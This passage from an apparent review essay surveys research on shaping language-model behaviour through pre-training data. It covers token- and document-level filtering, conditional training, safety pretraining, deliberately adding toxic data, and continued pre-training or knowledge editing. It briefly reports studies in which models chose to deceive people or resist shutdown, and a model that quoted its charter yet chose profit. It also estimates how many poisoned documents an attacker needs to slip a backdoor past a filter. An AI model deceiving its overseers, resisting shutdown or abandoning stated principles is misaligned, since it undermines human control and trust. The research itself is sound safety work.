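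Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that works on individual tokens instead of whole documents, and compared it directly with unlearning. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while leaving the rest of biology in. If an article on farming mentions a disease in one paragraph, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article, while a token filter can remove only the words about the disease. They either replaced those words with a blank marker or kept them as context but did not train the model to predict them.

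The largest model trained with blank markers predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both filters worked better in larger models.

They then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. This relearning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's features for unwanted topics. After filtering with blank markers, it took 13 times as many tokens as after RMU.

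Document filtering has a much smaller advantage here than in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues. It's hard to say why, because the studies used different model sizes, filters, later safeguards and tests. In both, however, knowledge a model never learned was harder to bring back than knowledge that was learned and then suppressed.

### Changing behaviour during pre-training

Behaviour is harder to filter than knowledge, because developers may want a model to recognise an insult without producing one. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the bad text and labelled it. Their best method was conditional training, in which an automatic scorer marks each sentence or line of code as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the text that follows each mark. Users then put the "good" mark in front of their requests.

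The experiments used GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was also effective, but for personal data and code style it reduced general ability more than any other method tested.

The study also varied when the marks began, while keeping the total amount of training the same. When the model saw the marks from the beginning, it produced 0.0013 items of personal data, such as names and e-mail addresses, per character of output. The rate was 0.0018 when the marks began halfway through and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. Even the last tenth is a far larger share of training than most developers spend on fine-tuning, so the usual practice might do even worse.

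In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea on a larger scale, with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. They scored web text for harmfulness and used a language model to rewrite some of the harmful passages with an explanation of the risks. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and lessons about why the request is wrong. After pre-training, every model received the same kind of safety tuning, which brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero.

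They then tuned the models on school mathematics, as a user might. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pre-training data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

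Replacing the harmful text with better text on the same subjects improved the result, but deleting it was worse than doing nothing. Maini and colleagues reduced the rate further, to 8.4%, by inserting a warning tag into harmful passages during pre-training. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure drops drafts likely to lead to the tag.

Introducing the tag only in later tuning gave a rate of about 30%. The model with the early tag also seems to have had the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, so the timing of the tag can't explain the whole difference between early and late repair.

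Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing more carefully. They trained models on only safe text at first, then added the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training, or never. With ordinary text generation, the models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest before any tuning, and the one trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. After tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. The search procedure that avoids the warning tag worked best when the tags had been present from the start of pre-training.

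Korbak and colleagues found instead that starting earlier is better, but their late-starting models had spent at least the first half of pre-training imitating unlabelled bad text, while those of Sam and colleagues had trained on safe text. A delay may do little harm if the model learns nothing during it that needs correcting. The comparison is imperfect because starting earlier also meant training on more of the new text, but safety did not simply rise with the amount.

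Adding good examples also worked better than deleting text in an experiment on how models predict an AI assistant will behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave 6.9-billion-parameter models a choice between two actions, one of which involved bad behavior such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. A model pre-trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%.

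The invented documents covered situations from the test questions, so the 9% might reflect memorised answers. But on separate questions that the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%. The difference also remained after the models went through identical later training. When the prompt told the finished assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

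### The case for keeping some bad data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They pre-trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model represents more concepts than its feature vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length one, they define its entanglement as

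E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all other concepts j.

If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary, subtracting 5 units along the toxicity direction also shifts the medical signal by 4 units. With an overlap of 0.2, the shift is only 1 unit, so a user can correct toxicity strongly without doing much other damage.

In a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. The evidence from the larger models is less direct. Linear probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the clean model. But more attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) reached high accuracy in the model trained on toxic text, which matters because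 the steering method that Li and colleagues used changes only the 30 best heads.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text, which gave the best results with steering. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic output.

| Later correction | Clean pre-training | 10% toxic text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
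| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering produced the lowest score but noticeably worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text. A better comparison is between weak steering of the model whose training data included toxic text and strong steering of the clean model. The weakly steered model produced less toxic output (16.3 against 19.8) and predicted ordinary text better (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88).

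The benefit depends on someone making the correction. A user who does nothing gets a more toxic model. A user who can only write prompts gains about three points and can't use steering, which requires access to the model's internals.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on particular facts. This explains most of the results, but it doesn't fully explain those of Tice and colleagues, where filtering did improve a general tendency, though much less than good examples did. In the same study, a model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI systems behaved better after later training than the ordinary model did, which fits the argument of Li and colleagues.

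A model doesn't always need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with blank markers refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily recognise words it has never learned to predict. But it has trouble telling unfamiliar subjects apart, so it could not easily refuse questions about infections while answering questions about the brain.

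Low-quality text is a separate issue from harmful text. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that when data were scarce, large models with enough training did best with no quality filter, because they could learn something even from poor text. As with slight label noise, a fault in the data does not always cause a fault in the model.

### What filters miss and what they remove by mistake

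Suppose 1% of 100 million documents are unwanted, and a filter catches 95% of the unwanted documents but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It deletes 950,000 unwanted documents and 4.95 million harmless ones, and leaves 50,000 unwanted documents in the data. Flagging fewer harmless documents would mean missing more of the unwanted ones.

How much harm is done by the documents a filter misses depends on the defect. Fifty thousand insults left among 100 million documents may have little effect. But 250 documents can be enough to create a backdoor, and if the filter catches 95% of them, an attacker needs to plant only about 5,000 for 250 to get through.

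Rathi and Radford measured the effect of errors by randomly reversing some of their filter's decisions. When the filter was accurate, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. A developer with a poor filter can compensate by deleting more text, which removes nearly all of the unwanted material but only part of the rest. Large models could still learn most other subjects from what was left, though they did somewhat worse on everything.

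Some users may need the harmless text that a filter deletes. The developers of *Evo 2*, a DNA model, left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). This makes the model less useful for designing weapons, but probably also for studying vaccines.

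Removing every known example may not remove the behaviour either. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced unsafe pictures after researchers filtered every unsafe image they could detect out of the training data. When the training data were 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web, 23.1% of test outputs were unsafe. The problem persisted with a different filter, so missed images are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model may be able to combine harmless things it has learned into an unsafe picture. Later tuning on safe images alone increased the share of unsafe outputs in every model, whereas tuning on Wikipedia left O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models unchanged.

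Some defects come from patterns across the whole dataset rather than from particular documents. Every tissue slide has a staining style, so a developer can't remove the link between hospital and diagnosis by deleting the slides that have one. Instead, the developer repairs the data by collecting or reweighting slides until tumours are equally common in each hospital's slides.

All of these methods also require the developer to know what to look for. A list of biological terms will not catch a small green square, and a classifier trained on insults will not detect that a language is missing. Removing duplicates or damaged files sometimes catches an unknown defect by luck, but developers often learn of such a defect only when the finished model fails.

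### Continuing pre-training on corrected data

Continued pre-training is a compromise between retraining from scratch and light tuning. Starting from the finished weights, the user resumes the original training task, such as predicting the next token, on corrected text. For example, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an attempt to make GPT-2 less toxic by training it further on non-toxic documents from a set of about 150,000.

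It normally requires all the weights, plus enough text to express the correction in many ways. It does not require the original data, though mixing in similar text helps to preserve other abilities. The computing time varies widely. Ballore's Sardinian model needed a few hours on one consumer graphics card. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 processor-hours for each full training run of 550 billion tokens, and report that making their change only in the last 50 billion or so gave most of the benefit. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, that last stage would take about 1,800 processor-hours.

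Most users want to correct an assistant, and training an assistant directly on plain documents can damage its other skills. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tests a way around this, called grafting. The researchers trained one copy of the base model on documents containing a new belief and another on the same amount of ordinary text, then added the difference to the assistant:

W_new = W_assistant + (W_corrected − W_control).

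Subtracting the control removes the effect of the extra training itself. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the resulting model resembled an assistant built from the corrected base model and avoided the collapse in school mathematics performance that direct training caused. The method requires the weights of both the base model and the assistant.

Later training can still change the outcome. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) continued a model's pre-training on documents about a charter of principles, then trained it on a task where it could choose profit over those principles. Models with different earlier training behaved very differently after supervised fine-tuning, but almost alike after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway, so it had retained the charter's content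 without acting on it.

A correction replaces an old association only if the new text contradicts it in the same contexts. Suppose a share q of the statements in some context give the new answer and the rest still give the old one. If the model gives the new answer probability p, its average loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. If a quarter of the statements in the mixed-in text still contain the error, the best prediction gives the old answer a probability of 25%, however long training lasts.

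A model can also keep both answers if something in the text tells it which to use. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, pre-trained models on yearly records of invented people who changed jobs over time. Models that read the records in random order learned to use the date and could name the right employer for each year. Models that read them in order of date mostly knew the latest employer and forgot the earlier ones. The most that the date can reduce the loss is

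I(V; Y | F),

the information that the year Y gives about the value V once the model knows which fact F is involved. In ordered records this was close to zero, because neighbouring records usually name the same employer.

This suggests that corrected text should look like the text that contained the error. If every corrected pathology report begins with "revised guideline", a model can learn to use the new grading scheme after those words and the old one everywhere else.

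Zhao and Zhu also measured how long an update takes. They used LoRA and stopped when the new answer became more likely than the old one, that is, when

D = ln p_old − ln p_new

fell to zero. If the old answer starts at 0.9 and the new one at 0.001, D is 6.8. Models trained in order of date needed 27–58% fewer steps, mainly because their first gradients were larger. Only a developer can choose that order, and a model trained this way loses more of its knowledge about the past.

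When training stops, the two answers might each have a probability of 0.45, so the user should train for longer and test other wordings. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model updated with LoRA still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded questions on one test. A method for resolving such conflicts reduced this to 1.3%. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) likewise reports that training a smaller model on facts that contradicted its existing knowledge only partly overwrote that knowledge.

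Even when a model stops giving an old answer, that answer may still be in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a language model stopped recalling old facts after training on new ones. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored its recall, while removing a random direction of the same size did not. The new facts did not contradict the old ones, so the experiment does not show that a direct correction would be as easy to reverse. Still, a model's failure to recall a fact after continued pre-training is weak evidence that the fact has been erased.

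### Who can make the repair

The developer has the training data, the training code and the earlier versions of the model, but usually not the cases where it fails, which a good repair to the data also needs. The hospital laboratory has such cases in the tumours the model missed, but it has no way to find the training slides that caused the errors.

Users also know little about how developers have already filtered their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives somewhat more detail. The model's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and left more specific detection of individual harms for future training runs. From this, a user can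 learn which broad categories the developers considered, but not whether the filter caused a particular gap or bias.

Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a safety report card, showing how its documents score for harmfulness and how often phrases from 14 harmful categories occur. A similar card for the tumour model could list the number of slides by hospital, scanner and diagnosis. The laboratory would then know, before adapting the model, whether most of the tumours came from one hospital.

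When the laboratory finds a failure, it can make the developer's search easier by sending the model version, the failure rate, and pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same tissue scanned on two machines. A developer is unlikely to repeat pre-training for one customer, but could correct the data for the next version if several customers report the same fault.

Meanwhile the laboratory still needs a local repair. If the developer has released the weights, nobody can recall the copies already in use. A corrected version does not automatically improve a model adapted from the old one, because a LoRA module trained for the old weights may not suit the new ones. The laboratory would have to adapt the new version from the beginning. It should keep the tiles that exposed the original fault out of the training set and use them to test whether the fault has gone.
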